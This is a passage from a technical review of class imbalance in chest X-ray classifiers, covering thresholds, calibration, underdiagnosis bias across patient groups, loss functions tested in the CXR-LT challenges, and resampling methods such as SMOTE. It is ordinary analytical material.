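The 0.5 threshold seems to be the main reason for so few positive calls, since even correct probabilities would rarely reach it for a finding this rare and a ranking this good. At a base rate of 2.7%, the evidence in a film has to favour cardiomegaly by 36 to 1 to give a probability of 0.5. Suppose the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier estimate for the COVID-19 networks. An AUROC of 0.830 then implies an average precision of about 0.185, almost exactly the measured value, so the assumption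 seems reasonable here. Under it, a perfectly calibrated network would make about 13 positive calls in 12,000 films and find 8 of the 324 enlarged hearts.

On the same assumption, lowering the threshold to the base rate would find about 243 of the 324 cases and raise about 2,900 false alarms, so about one alarm in 13 would be correct. Nagarajan and Venkatapathy recommend choosing a threshold for each label on held-out films, though they did not try it. The classifier would then flag some cases of cardiomegaly, but it would still be a weak test for it.

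The network was also poorly calibrated, at least for infiltration. If a network is well calibrated, more than half of the films that score above 0.5 should be positive. About 560 films scored above 0.5 for infiltration, but only 41.5% of them were positive, so the highest scores for that label were too high. The other 11 labels can't be checked this way because no film scored above 0.5 for any of them.

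The overall Brier score was 0.0453. Always predicting each label's base rate would score 0.0472, so using the X-rays improved the score by 4%. The overall score is also a poor measure of performance on rare findings. Infiltration, effusion and atelectasis account for more than half of the baseline score and hernia for 0.3%, so a network could get better or worse at detecting hernias without visibly changing the average.

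These results come from one small run, in which the network made four passes through 7,200 images. Shrinking the X-rays removed much of the detail needed to detect small findings. If the training sample resembled the whole collection, it included fewer than 200 enlarged hearts and about 15 hernias. Larger networks with full training have reached an AUROC of about 0.77 on the same benchmark. More training would probably spread out the scores and produce more positive predictions.

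A threshold for each label also has to suit the hospital that uses it. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, chose thresholds on one collection and applied them unchanged to others. One network trained on ChestX-ray14 had an average sensitivity of 0.79 and specificity of 0.88 on that collection. On MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a Boston hospital, its sensitivity was 0.96 and its specificity 0.18. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.921 to 0.652, so new thresholds alone would not have restored its performance. Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025) note in *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* that thresholds set by manufacturers often cannot be customized, so a hospital may be unable to choose its own.

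### What full training changes

Mosquera and colleagues trained the same network design, DenseNet-121, on the full-size collections ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert. They used one frontal film per patient and an unweighted loss, and trained for 100 passes on each of five random splits per collection. On ChestX-ray14, edema and effusion had nearly the same AUROC, 0.91 and 0.89, but their average precisions were 0.05 and 0.39.

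Mosquera and colleagues conclude that the network is of little use for edema, and that AUROC hides this. They are right about its usefulness if someone has to follow up every alarm. But the gap in average precision doesn't mean that the network is worse at recognizing edema, because the score expected from random guessing also differs with the base rate. *An aggregate method for thorax diseases classification* prints base rates next to results, so readers can take this difference into account.

 

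The paper reports that a reproduction of CheXNet, a well-known chest X-ray network, had an average precision of 0.150 for edema and 0.501 for effusion. Random guessing would score about the base rate, which was 0.021 for edema and 0.119 for effusion. Relative to guessing, the network ranked edema better, at 7.3 times the base rate compared with 4.2 times for effusion. Its average precision for edema was also three times that in the experiment by Mosquera and colleagues. Keeping one X-ray per patient may explain part of the difference, since very ill patients have many X-rays and dropping the repeats would make edema rarer.

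Classifiers can also rank images poorly on rare labels. In 2017, Wang and colleagues noticed that their network had trouble learning the positives, so they re-weighted the loss to count a positive label about 24 times as much as a negative one. AUROC rose most for the four rarest of the eight labels: from 0.516 to 0.633 for pneumonia, from 0.726 to 0.814 for cardiomegaly, from 0.655 to 0.716 for nodules and from 0.767 to 0.789 for pneumothorax. The four most common labels each gained less than 0.01. A base-rate offset cannot lower AUROC, so something about the surplus of negatives had hurt the learning itself, at least in that network. The comparison has no repeated runs, and X-rays of the same patient could appear in both the training and the test set.

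### The Brier score split by class

Mosquera and colleagues calculated the Brier score separately for positives and negatives. For rare findings, the error was far higher on positives, which the ordinary score did not show. They interpret a high sum of the two scores as a sign that the probabilities will not support useful decisions.

Calibrated probabilities can also give a high total, so that reading is too strong. For the perfectly calibrated cardiomegaly network in the calculation above, the error would be about 0.80 on the positives and 0.002 on the negatives, for a total of about 0.80. Predicting 0.5 for every film would give a lower total of 0.50. Adding 3.58 to every logit, which removes the base-rate offset, would reduce the network's total to about 0.34 without changing how it ranks the films. Yet the original probabilities would support good decisions with a suitable threshold.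 The split is still useful for showing how low the positives score, provided that the same figures for a constant prediction are reported beside it.

Many studies of chest X-ray classifiers don't report how well they perform on the class with fewer examples. Mosquera and colleagues reviewed 68 papers from 2019 and 2020, excluding those on COVID-19. In 54 of them, the smaller class made up less than a third of the test set. Of these, 50 used AUROC or accuracy as the main measure, 30 gave no measure, such as precision or an F-score, that reflects performance on the smaller class, and only 9 considered calibration or uncertainty. A later version of the study, *Class imbalance on medical image classification* (2024), reaches the same conclusions and also recommends an adjusted form of average precision. Rafferty and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most evaluations still ignore thresholds and the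 fact that some errors are more harmful than others, but they did not count papers, so it is hard to tell whether evaluation practice has changed.

### Findings that nobody mentioned

Labels taken from reports also miss abnormalities because radiologists do not list everything they see. *Boosting the Rule-Out Accuracy of Deep Disease Detection Using Class Weight Modifiers* (Karargyris, Wong and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of shoulder arthritis, which a radiologist may leave out of the report when the patient has just had an accident. The radiologist may also have missed the finding. Karargyris and colleagues looked at 150 films labelled normal or without findings, and 6% of them showed an abnormality. If that share held in ChestX-ray14, about 3,600 of its "No Finding" films would be abnormal, which is more than the number labelled cardiomegaly. The sample had only nine abnormal films,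 so the true share could easily be 3% or nearly 12%.

CheXpert's software leaves a label blank when the report does not mention the finding. But Irvin and colleagues publish positive, uncertain and negative counts that add up to all 187,641 studies for every label, so the negatives must include the blanks. Mosquera and colleagues left blank and uncertain labels out of the training loss, which raises the base rates. Two networks trained on CheXpert can therefore have learned quite different offsets.

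Suppose radiologists mention a finding in a random 70% of the cases where it is present. The network then learns the probability that the report mentions the finding, which is 0.7 times the probability that the finding is present. A film with a true probability of 0.6 gets a score of 0.42, which is below the default threshold of 0.5. The scores are miscalibrated, but the films keep the same ranking. If omissions depend on the patient or the reason for the X-ray, the ranking gets worse too. Test labels from the same reports hide these errors, because when the network detects an unmentioned finding, it is counted as a false alarm.

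Karargyris and colleagues tried giving less weight to findings that a report didn't mention. They used about 204,000 films from MIMIC-CXR and gave the network two outputs per finding, such as "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax". When a report mentioned neither, they set both labels to 0 and reduced the loss on both outputs, with the larger reduction on "no pneumothorax", where a 0 is least informative. They tested only on films whose reports stated whether the finding was present or absent.

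| Output | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| No pneumothorax | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Pulmonary edema | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| No pulmonary edema | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Consolidation | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| No consolidation | 0.83 | 0.84 |

These results are for a DenseNet-201, and a network of the team's own design gave similar ones. The large gains are all on the negated outputs, and re-weighting barely improved the detection of disease. The gains are also less impressive than they look, because "no pneumothorax" is the opposite of "pneumothorax" on the test films, and reversing the original pneumothorax score would have given an AUROC of 0.81 with no new training. Re-weighting corrected the "no pneumothorax" output, which had mostly been learning whether the radiologist mentioned pneumothorax, because among the training films labelled 0 for that output, those with no mention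 outnumbered actual cases by about 13 to 1.

In CheXpert, counting hedged findings of atelectasis as positive doubles its base rate, from 15.6% to 31.3%. Irvin and colleagues found that counting hedged findings as positive rather than negative gave a better AUROC for atelectasis (0.858 against 0.811) but a worse one for consolidation (0.899 against 0.932). They tested on 200 studies and the confidence intervals overlap, so neither difference is well established.

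### Who is wrongly labelled "No Finding"

Classifiers miss disease more often in some groups of patients than in others. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained networks on ChestX-ray14, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and the three combined, and measured how often patients with a finding were labelled "No Finding". In MIMIC-CXR, this happened more often to women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. The same groups were less likely to be wrongly labelled ill, so the networks were biased towards "No Finding" for them rather than just making more errors of every kind.

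Different base rates could produce this pattern. If a film's appearance is twice as likely with disease as without it, the probability of "No Finding" is 0.60 in a group where 75% of patients have no finding, and 0.25 in a group where 40% have none. A sick patient with this film gets the label "No Finding" only in the first group. The network can infer age and sex from the film, so it does not need patient records. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a simple classifier using a network's internal features identified women with an AUROC of 0.92 and patients aged 18 to 40 with 0.94. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues report that far fewer of the under-20s were ill, and that a "No Finding" label was more often correct for women and for younger patients.

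Still, nobody has shown that the class ratio is the cause, and several results are hard to explain by the class ratio alone. Only 9% of CheXpert studies are labeled "No Finding", so the overall ratio should make a network less likely to predict that label, yet women and younger patients fared worst there too. In ChestX-ray14, where most films are "No Finding", the pattern reversed, and men and patients over 80 fared worst. This is weak evidence, because the over-80s had only 37 test films with the label and the hospital admits only patients with illnesses it is studying.

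The bias may also come from the labels. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that doctors already underdiagnose some of the same groups, so the reports themselves may be biased. They add that nobody had checked whether the labelling software works equally well for everyone. A network trained on biased labels would reproduce the bias at any class ratio.

Yang and colleagues later tested CheXzero, a network that learned from X-rays paired with their reports, without any disease labels. On MIMIC-CXR, it also gave false "No Finding" results more often to women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40. The effect therefore doesn't require explicit labels. But the reports contain the same omissions and the same proportions of disease, so the result doesn't show which of the two is responsible. On 666 CheXpert images, CheXzero's gaps between groups were also larger than those of three radiologists,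 though the published p-values, as small as 10^−206, greatly overstate the certainty that 666 images can provide.

Rafferty and colleagues discarded some of the surplus "No Finding" films before training and still found gaps between groups. On CheXpert, AUROC was 0.853 for men and 0.798 for women. AUROC measures how well a classifier ranks diseased films above healthy ones, so at least some of the gap comes from the ranking. They link the gap to the shortage of women in CheXpert, but AUROC was also higher for men in PadChest, where women are the majority. The experiment also doesn't rule out the class ratio as a cause, since about 69% of their ChestX-ray14 films were still "No Finding" even then. A cleaner test would give every group the same share of healthy patients and use labels from radiologists who had reread the films.

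Setting a separate threshold for each group could equalize the error rates even if the cause of the difference is unknown. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues are wary of this because small groups provide too few films to set a threshold accurately, each added attribute multiplies the number of thresholds, and people describe their own race differently in different circumstances. If the networks rank one group's films less accurately than another's, equalizing the error rates may also require deliberately worsening the predictions for the better-served group.

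## Loss functions for rare findings in the CXR-LT chest X-ray challenge

Choosing a threshold for each label leaves the trained network unchanged. Another remedy is to change the training loss so that the few positives count for more. The largest public test of this remedy on chest X-rays is CXR-LT, a series of contests held in 2023, 2024 and 2026. LT stands for "long-tailed", meaning that a few findings are common and most are rare. Teams train on the same films, and the organizers rank them by mAP on films whose labels are hidden. mAP gives every finding equal weight, so a rare finding such as hernia counts as much as a common one such as effusion.

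A loss that only removes the base-rate offset doesn't change how the X-rays are ranked, so it doesn't improve mAP, even if the network then finds far more disease at a threshold of 0.5.

### From cross-entropy to asymmetric loss

If p is the network's score for a finding, binary cross-entropy is

positive film: −log p

negative film: −log(1 − p)

The simplest change is to multiply the positive term of the loss by a weight w. The loss is then lowest when the network's predicted odds are w times the true odds, so the ideal logit rises by log w. At a 5% base rate, w = 19 cancels the offset that the base rate adds to the logit. For a network that has learned everything it can, weighting positives is equivalent to moving the threshold. It can improve the ranking only by changing what an imperfect network learns, as it seems to have done for Wang and colleagues in 2017.

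Focal loss, which came from the study of object detectors described earlier, shrinks the loss on examples that the network already gets right:

positive film: −(1 − p)^γ log p

negative film: −p^γ log(1 − p)

Park, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Asymmetric Loss for Multi-Label Long-Tailed Learning*, point out its weakness here, which is that positives and negatives share the exponent γ. An exponent large enough to silence the easy negatives also weakens the scarce positives. Asymmetric loss gives each class its own exponent and subtracts a margin m from the scores of negatives:

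positive film: −(1 − p)^γ₊ log p

negative film: −q^γ₋ log(1 − q), where q = max(p − m, 0)

Negatives that score below m contribute nothing to the loss. *CheXFusion* (Kim, 2023), which won the first contest, used γ₊ = 1, γ₋ = 4 and m = 0.05. The table applies these settings to two films that both score 0.1 for some finding. One doesn't have the finding (an easy negative) and the other does (a missed positive).

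| Loss | Easy negative | Missed positive | Easy negatives needed to equal one missed positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.105 | 2.30 | 22 |
| Cross-entropy, positives weighted by 19 | 0.105 | 43.7 | 415 |
| Focal, exponent 2 | 0.00105 | 1.87 | 1,770 |
| Asymmetric, exponents 1 and 4, margin 0.05 | 0.00000032 | 2.07 | 6.5 million |

Under asymmetric loss, q is 0.05 for the easy negative, so its loss is 0.05⁴ × 0.0513. The missed positive's loss is 0.9 × 2.30. At a 5% base rate, there are 19 easy negatives for each missed positive. Their combined loss is 2.0 under cross-entropy, nearly as much as the positive's, but only 0.000006 under asymmetric loss.

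The gradients shift in the same way. Under asymmetric loss, the gradient on the missed positive's logit is about 350,000 times as large as the gradient on the easy negative's, compared with 9 times under cross-entropy. Asymmetric loss still penalizes false alarms, giving a negative that scores 0.9 a loss of 0.99, compared with 2.30 under cross-entropy.

Asymmetric loss makes a network's scores less reliable as probabilities. If a network has only the 5% base rate to go on, the loss with Kim's settings is lowest at a score of about 0.42 instead of 0.05. By the same calculation, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of about 0.15, so using the default threshold of 0.5 amounts to assuming that a miss is nearly six times as bad as a false alarm. That may be a better assumption than equal harm, but nobody chose it, and a team could have achieved the same effect by lowering the threshold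 on a network trained with an ordinary loss.

### Margins, deferred weights and retrained classifiers

Label-distribution-aware margin loss (LDAM) makes the network clear a higher bar on rare findings. Sulake (2026), in *Loss Design and Architecture Selection for Long-Tailed Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Classification*, adapted it from single-label problems to yes-or-no outputs. In that form, the loss for a positive film with logit z is

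−log σ(z − Δ), where Δ = C / n^(1/4)

Here n is the number of examples and C is a constant. A finding with 100 examples gets a margin about 3.2 times as large as one with 10,000. If Δ is 1, a positive example that scores 0.9 has a loss of 0.26 instead of 0.11, so training keeps raising its score after cross-entropy would nearly have stopped. This is meant to help the model correctly classify new cases that look a little different from the few in the training set.

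Weighting rare classes heavily from the start can distort what a network learns from their few positive examples. Deferred re-weighting (DRW) therefore starts with equal weights and introduces class weights late in training. Sulake introduced them after 60% of training, making each class's weight inversely proportional to its frequency. Classifier retraining instead completes ordinary training first, then freezes the part of the network that extracts image features, resets the final layer that turns those features into scores, and trains only that layer on a class-balanced sample.

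These methods looked promising on chest X-rays before the contests began. *Long-Tailed Classification of Thorax Diseases on Chest X-Ray* (Holste, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested them on networks that had to choose between diseases in versions of ChestX-ray14 and MIMIC-CXR. With plain cross-entropy, accuracy on the three rarest diseases in ChestX-ray14 was 1.7%. Re-weighting always helped, and on MIMIC-CXR it raised the accuracy of focal loss, averaged over common, medium and rare diseases, from 18.1% to between 27.8% and 29.9%, depending on the weights. Classifier retraining did best on ChestX-ray14, with re-weighted LDAM and deferred re-weighting close behind.

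Those gains are in accuracy, which can rise just from removing the base-rate offset, so the 2022 results can't show how much of the improvement came from better discrimination. Results from the later contests can show this because they use mAP.

### Experiments that changed only the loss

Contest entries differ in many ways, so the best evidence comes from teams that tested different loss functions on the same network. Kim used a small ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and Park and colleagues used a larger one, both on the 2023 data. Sulake used ResNet-50, an older design, on the 2026 data. All figures are mean average precision (mAP).

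| Experiment | Cross-entropy | Weighted cross-entropy | Focal | Asymmetric | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | 0.311 | 0.311 | not tried | 0.313 | 0.314 (weighted asymmetric) |
| Park and colleagues | 0.314 | not tried | 0.295 | 0.317 | 0.323 (robust asymmetric) |
| Sulake | 0.325 | not tried | not tried | 0.067 | 0.424 (LDAM with DRW) |

In Kim's experiment, the best loss added 0.003 overall and 0.006 on the eight rarest findings, from 0.122 to 0.128. The gains may have been small partly because the weights were mild. Kim weighted positives by e^(1−ρ) and negatives by e^ρ, where ρ is the finding's base rate, so a positive counts at most 2.7 times as much as a negative. The gains may also have been small because these findings were rare only as a share of the training set. The eight rarest averaged 1,877 positive films each out of 264,849, far more than the 45 tuberculosis films in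 the experiment by Rajaraman and colleagues.

Other changes raised the score more. Replacing the final layer with one that uses different parts of the image for each finding added 0.008. Training on three further X-ray collections, using the network's own predictions to fill in missing labels, added 0.014. Combining the front and side views of the same patient raised the score of a larger version of the network from 0.340 to 0.372, which won the challenge.

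Park and colleagues designed their robust asymmetric loss to reduce the penalty on negatives with high scores. They expand the loss as a polynomial and multiply the negative part by 1.5 − p, where p is the model's score, so a negative scored 0.9 gets a factor of 0.6 and one scored 0.1 gets 1.4. This could suit labels taken from reports, where some high-scoring negatives are findings that the radiologist didn't mention. The loss had the best mAP in their comparison, but the differences are hard to distinguish from noise. Focal loss scored 0.019 below cross-entropy on larger images but 0.003 above it on smaller ones. They also report an mAP for asymmetric loss of 0.317 in one table and 0.307 in another, for what they describe as the same network and image size.

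Sulake reports much larger improvements and declines. The asymmetric run had an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance. Sulake says the exponents, 0 for positives and 4 for negatives, suppressed the gradients from the positives. But an exponent of 0 leaves the loss for positives the same as in cross-entropy, and the exponent of 4 weakens only the loss for negatives. This should raise scores, but Sulake describes scores near zero. Since asymmetric loss worked normally for Kim and for Park and colleagues, a failed training run or a coding error is more likely than a flaw in the loss.

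The gain of 0.099 from LDAM with deferred re-weighting is the strongest result in favour of a new loss, but AUROC rose only from 0.841 to 0.844, and the F-score (F1) fell from 0.322 to 0.268. Retraining the classifier afterwards raised AUROC to 0.883 and mAP only slightly, to 0.430. Sulake recommends LDAM as the default and says that it performed best on every network, but the published table compares losses only on ResNet-50. The table also gives the same four figures for two different networks, which suggests a copying error. How meaningful the 0.099 gain is depends on how many films it was measured on, and some findings in the 2026 contest had very few.

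### The 2026 contest by frequency of finding

The 2026 edition moved from MIMIC-CXR to PadChest, a Spanish collection. Its training set has 142,928 films with labels taken from radiologists' reports, and a finding that the report doesn't mention counts as negative. For the 1,620 development films and 1,400 test films, radiologists checked the labels against both the image and the report. This is an important improvement because software can mislabel reports. In *Towards long-tailed, multi-label disease classification from chest X-ray*, Holste, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had people reread 406 of the test reports from the 2023 contest. The labeling software had marked pneumonia in 28% of them, and the readers marked it in 5%.

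Entries had to score 30 labels, including "Normal". *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes six entries in detail and breaks down their average precision by how common each finding is.

| Entry and loss | All 30 | Normal | Over 10% | 1–10% | 0.1–1% | Under 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVMAIL x MIHL, distribution-balanced | 0.585 | 0.873 | 0.734 | 0.484 | 0.468 | 0.826 |
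| Cool Peace, no special loss listed | 0.483 | 0.870 | 0.736 | 0.489 | 0.455 | 0.328 |
| VIU, asymmetric | 0.460 | 0.835 | 0.695 | 0.424 | 0.435 | 0.381 |
| Bibimbap-Bueno, asymmetric | 0.430 | 0.852 | 0.690 | 0.429 | 0.359 | 0.347 |
| Sulake, LDAM | 0.395 | 0.796 | 0.661 | 0.384 | 0.368 | 0.258 |
| UGIVIA, asymmetric and contrastive | 0.236 | 0.780 | 0.568 | 0.281 | 0.157 | 0.038 |

The winning entry did better on the very rarest findings than on common ones, an exception to Dong and colleagues' conclusion that performance falls consistently as findings get rarer. Their conclusion is roughly right for most entries. Five of these rare findings account for 98% of the winner's lead over second place: hydropneumothorax (air and fluid around the lung), emphysema, pneumothorax, pneumoperitoneum (free air in the abdomen) and subcutaneous emphysema (air under the skin). Over the other 25 labels,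 the two entries differ by an average of 0.003.

The scores for hydropneumothorax suggest that the test set contained only one case. With one positive film, average precision is 1 divided by that film's rank. The winner's score of 1.000 would put the film first, the second-placed entry's 0.013 about 77th, and the fourth-placed entry's 0.167 sixth. Moving the film from 77th to first would raise mAP by 0.033, a third of the winning margin, but would raise AUROC, averaged over the 30 labels, by only about 0.002. Sulake's new loss may have gained so much mAP and so little AUROC in the same way, since moving a few films to the top of their lists would be enough.

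Dong and colleagues resampled the test films to calculate 95% intervals of 0.540 to 0.621 for the winner and 0.473 to 0.543 for the runner-up. These intervals understate the uncertainty from the rarest findings. If a finding has only one positive film and the network ranks it first, every resample that includes the film gives that finding a perfect score, and resamples without it drop the finding from the average. The intervals therefore don't reflect uncertainty about how the network would rank a film from the next patient with hydropneumothorax.

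### Ranking, decisions and a doubtful calibration score

The entries rank differently when they are scored on yes-or-no decisions about each finding. The F1 scores use a threshold of 0.5 for every finding, according to *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the contest.

| Entry | mAP | AUROC | F1 | Precision | Sensitivity | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
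| CVMAIL x MIHL | 0.585 | 0.926 | 0.352 | 0.590 | 0.296 | 0.920 |
| Cool Peace | 0.483 | 0.919 | 0.316 | 0.531 | 0.267 | 0.918 |
| VIU | 0.460 | 0.883 | 0.450 | 0.439 | 0.505 | 0.801 |
| Bibimbap-Bueno | 0.430 | 0.875 | 0.248 | 0.450 | 0.207 | 0.916 |
| Sulake | 0.395 | 0.859 | 0.095 | 0.368 | 0.061 | 0.612 |
| UGIVIA | 0.236 | 0.776 | 0.235 | 0.168 | 0.520 | 0.726 |

The winner ranks films best but detects only 30% of positives, averaged across findings. VIU ranks them less well but detects 51% and has the highest F1. Sulake's entry detects only 6%, despite an AUROC of 0.859. The low sensitivity is mainly a threshold problem, and the short overview gives the same explanation, that VIU's scores suit the threshold better. Asymmetric loss could explain VIU's higher sensitivity, since it raises scores, but Bibimbap-Bueno also used it and detected only 21%. Tuning a threshold for each finding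 on the development films would have made the F1 comparison fairer.

The reported expected calibration error (ECE) ranges from 0.61 to 0.92, and Dong and colleagues interpret the high values as poor calibration. But the winning entry's 0.92 can't be the usual ECE. Most of the findings are rare, so an average gap of 0.92 would require scores above 0.9 on nearly every film. At a threshold of 0.5, a network with such scores would classify nearly everything as positive, but this one missed 70% of positives.

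The program may have compared the score for a finding with the accuracy of the yes-or-no decision. For a healthy film with a score of 0.03, the decision "negative" is almost always right, so the gap is close to 0.95 even though the score is good. Sulake's failed asymmetric run fits this explanation. It gave scores near zero to most findings and has the highest ECE in that paper, 0.953, although a network that always outputs zero would have a true ECE equal to the base rate, here about 0.05. If the explanation is correct, the ECE column ranks the entries in nearly the reverse of their true order, and the entry with 0.612 has scores that average about a third for findings that are mostly absent.

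### Why the winner added a normal gate

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Handling Supervision Scarcity in Chest X-Ray Classification*, describe the winning entry. Its loss shares a name with the 2020 distribution-balanced loss, which aimed to stop the many negatives from pushing scores too low. This version subtracts a margin from the logits of positives, as LDAM does, and multiplies each finding's cross-entropy by a weight that grows with

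(1 − β) / (1 − β^n), where β = 0.9999

and n is the number of examples of the finding. At full strength, a finding with 100 examples gets about 64 times the weight of one with 10,000. The weight applies equally to the finding's positives and negatives, so it gives rare findings a larger share of the training without removing their base-rate offset. The team also repeated films that show rare findings. If a finding appears in a share f of films and T is a chosen cut-off, its films appear √(T/f) times as often, up to a cap. With T at 1%, a finding in 0.01% of films would appear ten times as often.

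Both the margin and the repeated films push up the scores for rare findings, and some healthy films will rise too. Nothing in the network prevents this, because each finding has its own output and a film can score high for "Normal" and for pneumothorax at once. The team therefore added a step after training, called normal gating, that multiplies each abnormal score by

(1 − score for "Normal")^0.5

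The gate lowers a pneumothorax score of 0.50 to 0.10 when the film's score for "Normal" is 0.96, and to 0.40 when it is 0.36. "Normal" has far more training examples than the rare findings and is one of the labels the network ranks best, so the gate uses a reliable output to correct unreliable ones.

Pham and colleagues note that the gate keeps the order of the abnormal findings within a film. It does change the order of the films for each finding, so it can raise average precision, which shifting the threshold can't do. For a finding with one or two positive films, removing a few dozen healthy films from the top of the list raises average precision greatly. But the gate may cause the network to miss a small abnormality on a film that otherwise looks healthy, because it lowers the abnormality's score when the network scores the film as normal. This strengthens the network's tendency to report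 no disease. The paper doesn't report results without the gate, so its benefit and the number of such misses are unknown.

UGIVIA used a stricter version, in which a first network classified films as normal or abnormal and only those classified as abnormal went on to a second network. A film wrongly classified as normal could not be diagnosed correctly. UGIVIA came last of the six entries, though it also used the smallest images and an old network design.

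### What a leaderboard can prove about a loss

Holste and colleagues noted that only the top five entries of 2023 re-weighted the loss, and that their lead was largest on uncommon findings. They concluded that re-weighting had clear benefits for rare diseases. On findings in under 1% of films, those five scored between 0.220 and 0.246, and the other four between 0.086 and 0.216. The best of the other four, which oversampled rare findings instead, scored only 0.004 less than the weakest of the top five. The entries also differed in their networks, image sizes, pretraining and use of ensembles. In Kim's own comparison, the winner's special loss contributed only 0.003 to an mAP of 0.372, so the leaderboard can be a misleading guide to how much the loss helps.

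The pattern didn't hold in later contests. In 2024, with 258,871 training films and 40 labels, the top four entries scored between 0.277 and 0.281. The summary table in *CXR-LT 2024* (Lin, Holste and colleagues, 2025) doesn't list the winner among the entries that re-weighted the loss. In 2026, the runner-up listed no special loss and matched the winner on all but a few findings. Dong and colleagues caution that their leaderboard compares complete systems, including each team's pretraining. The short overview attributes the winner's success to a model pretrained on images and text together, but according to Pham and colleagues, that model handled only a separate task on six findings that had no training labels. For the 30 labels discussed here, they used a convolutional network pretrained on MIMIC-CXR films.

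Sulake's entry fell from an mAP of 0.522 in development to 0.395 on the final test. Sulake blames overfitting to an internal validation set, poor calibration, badly chosen thresholds and ensembles tuned for ranking. Thresholds can't affect mAP, and neither can calibration that preserves the order of the films. Overfitting to an internal set is also doubtful, because the figures for one of Sulake's models match the team's scores on the public development leaderboard to three decimals, so they seem to come from the official development films. Those films came from the same source as the test films, and the winner scored almost the same on both (0.583 and 0.585). A more likely cause is choosing between many models by their scores on the same films, when the result for several findings depends on one or two films. During development, 23 teams made 2,475 submissions and saw a score after each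 one.

The teams in second, third and fourth place on the development leaderboard had mAPs of about 0.53. On the final test, all three fell to the bottom of the table, with mAPs of about 0.058 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same as random guessing. Their networks may have worked, because a network that ranks films well is unlikely to lose all of that ability on films from the same hospital, and a file of predictions with its rows in the wrong order would produce exactly this result. The short overview instead cites these scores as evidence of how difficult the task is.

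Work outside the contest suggests that pretraining can matter more than the loss. Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *Med-AR*, trained every network with the same weighted asymmetric loss and the same type of final layer, and varied only how the image-reading part was pretrained. On rare findings in MIMIC-CXR, average precision was 0.103 after pretraining that matched images to reports and 0.144 after pretraining that generated text about the images. That gain of 0.041 is about seven times what Kim got from the loss on rare findings, although the label sets differ. The gain can't be credited to the pretraining method alone, because the text-generating pretraining also used extra annotations marking where abnormalities were. On the company's own films, pretraining that matched images to reports was still better for rare findings.

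## Resampling tested on patient records and bone X-rays

Entrants in the chest X-ray contests mostly changed how much each film counts in the loss. Resampling, an older remedy, changes the training data so that positives and negatives are about equally common. Researchers disagree over whether to do this. Much of the machine learning literature treats imbalance as a flaw in the data, while several groups of medical statisticians argue that imbalance is harmless in itself and that correcting it makes predictions worse. *Resampling methods for class imbalance in clinical prediction models*, a November 2025 protocol for a review of the clinical literature, still treats the question as open.

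Most of the evidence comes from patient records, which are tables with at most a few dozen columns, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. The findings on calibration should also apply to images because they follow from Bayes' rule. The findings on discrimination may not, because an image network has to learn which features to look for in the pixels, while a model with eight columns is given its features.

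### Three ways to balance a dataset

In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease. Random undersampling keeps those 50 and draws 50 of the 950 healthy patients at random, so it discards 900 records. Random oversampling keeps everyone and draws repeatedly at random from the 50 until there are 950 diseased records, so each diseased patient appears about 19 times.

SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) invents new positives. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, count more than 34,000 works that cite the 2002 paper that introduced it. SMOTE takes a positive patient, finds the five positives with the most similar measurements, picks one of them at random and places an artificial patient somewhere on the straight line between the two:

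new patient = patient + λ × (neighbour − patient), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1

If one woman with ovarian cancer is 40 and has a 60 mm tumour, and a neighbouring patient in the data is 50 and has a 100 mm tumour, then λ = 0.25 gives an artificial patient aged 42.5 with a 70 mm tumour. Interpolation works for ages and diameters but not for categories, which need rounding or a modified method. It also works poorly for images, because a point halfway between two X-rays shows both overlaid.

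### Why predicted risks come out too high

The shadow in the running example appears in 20 of the 50 diseased patients and 38 of the 950 healthy ones, so a patient with the shadow has a 34% chance of disease. Undersampling keeps all 20 diseased patients with the shadow but only about 2 of the 38 healthy ones, which raises the proportion with disease to 20/22, or 91%. Oversampling increases the 20 to 380 and keeps all 38 healthy ones, which gives 380/418, also 91%. A model trained on either set learns that the shadow means a 91% risk. Balancing has removed the base-rate offset, so every score is too high for the real population.

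If resampling did nothing else, reversing it would take one line of arithmetic. With s for the score of a model trained on equal numbers and π for the real base rate, Bayes' rule gives

corrected risk = s × π / (s × π + (1 − s) × (1 − π))

For s = 0.91 and π = 0.05, the result is again 0.34. Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, worked out how random resampling changes probabilities and proposed a plug-in correction for models trained on balanced data. In simulations and on records from a large stroke trial, the uncorrected models were very poorly calibrated, while the corrected ones were generally better calibrated and discriminated equally well.

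SMOTE changes the base rate and also fills the gaps between positives with artificial patients, so the positives in training no longer have the same spread of measurements as real ones. The likelihood ratio that the model learns is then wrong too, and the base-rate correction cannot repair it because it only shifts scores by a constant. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) confirms this with ensembles of decision trees on five datasets. The correction repaired the scores after undersampling but not after SMOTE, and calibration worsened with more oversampling.

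### Tests on clinical prediction models

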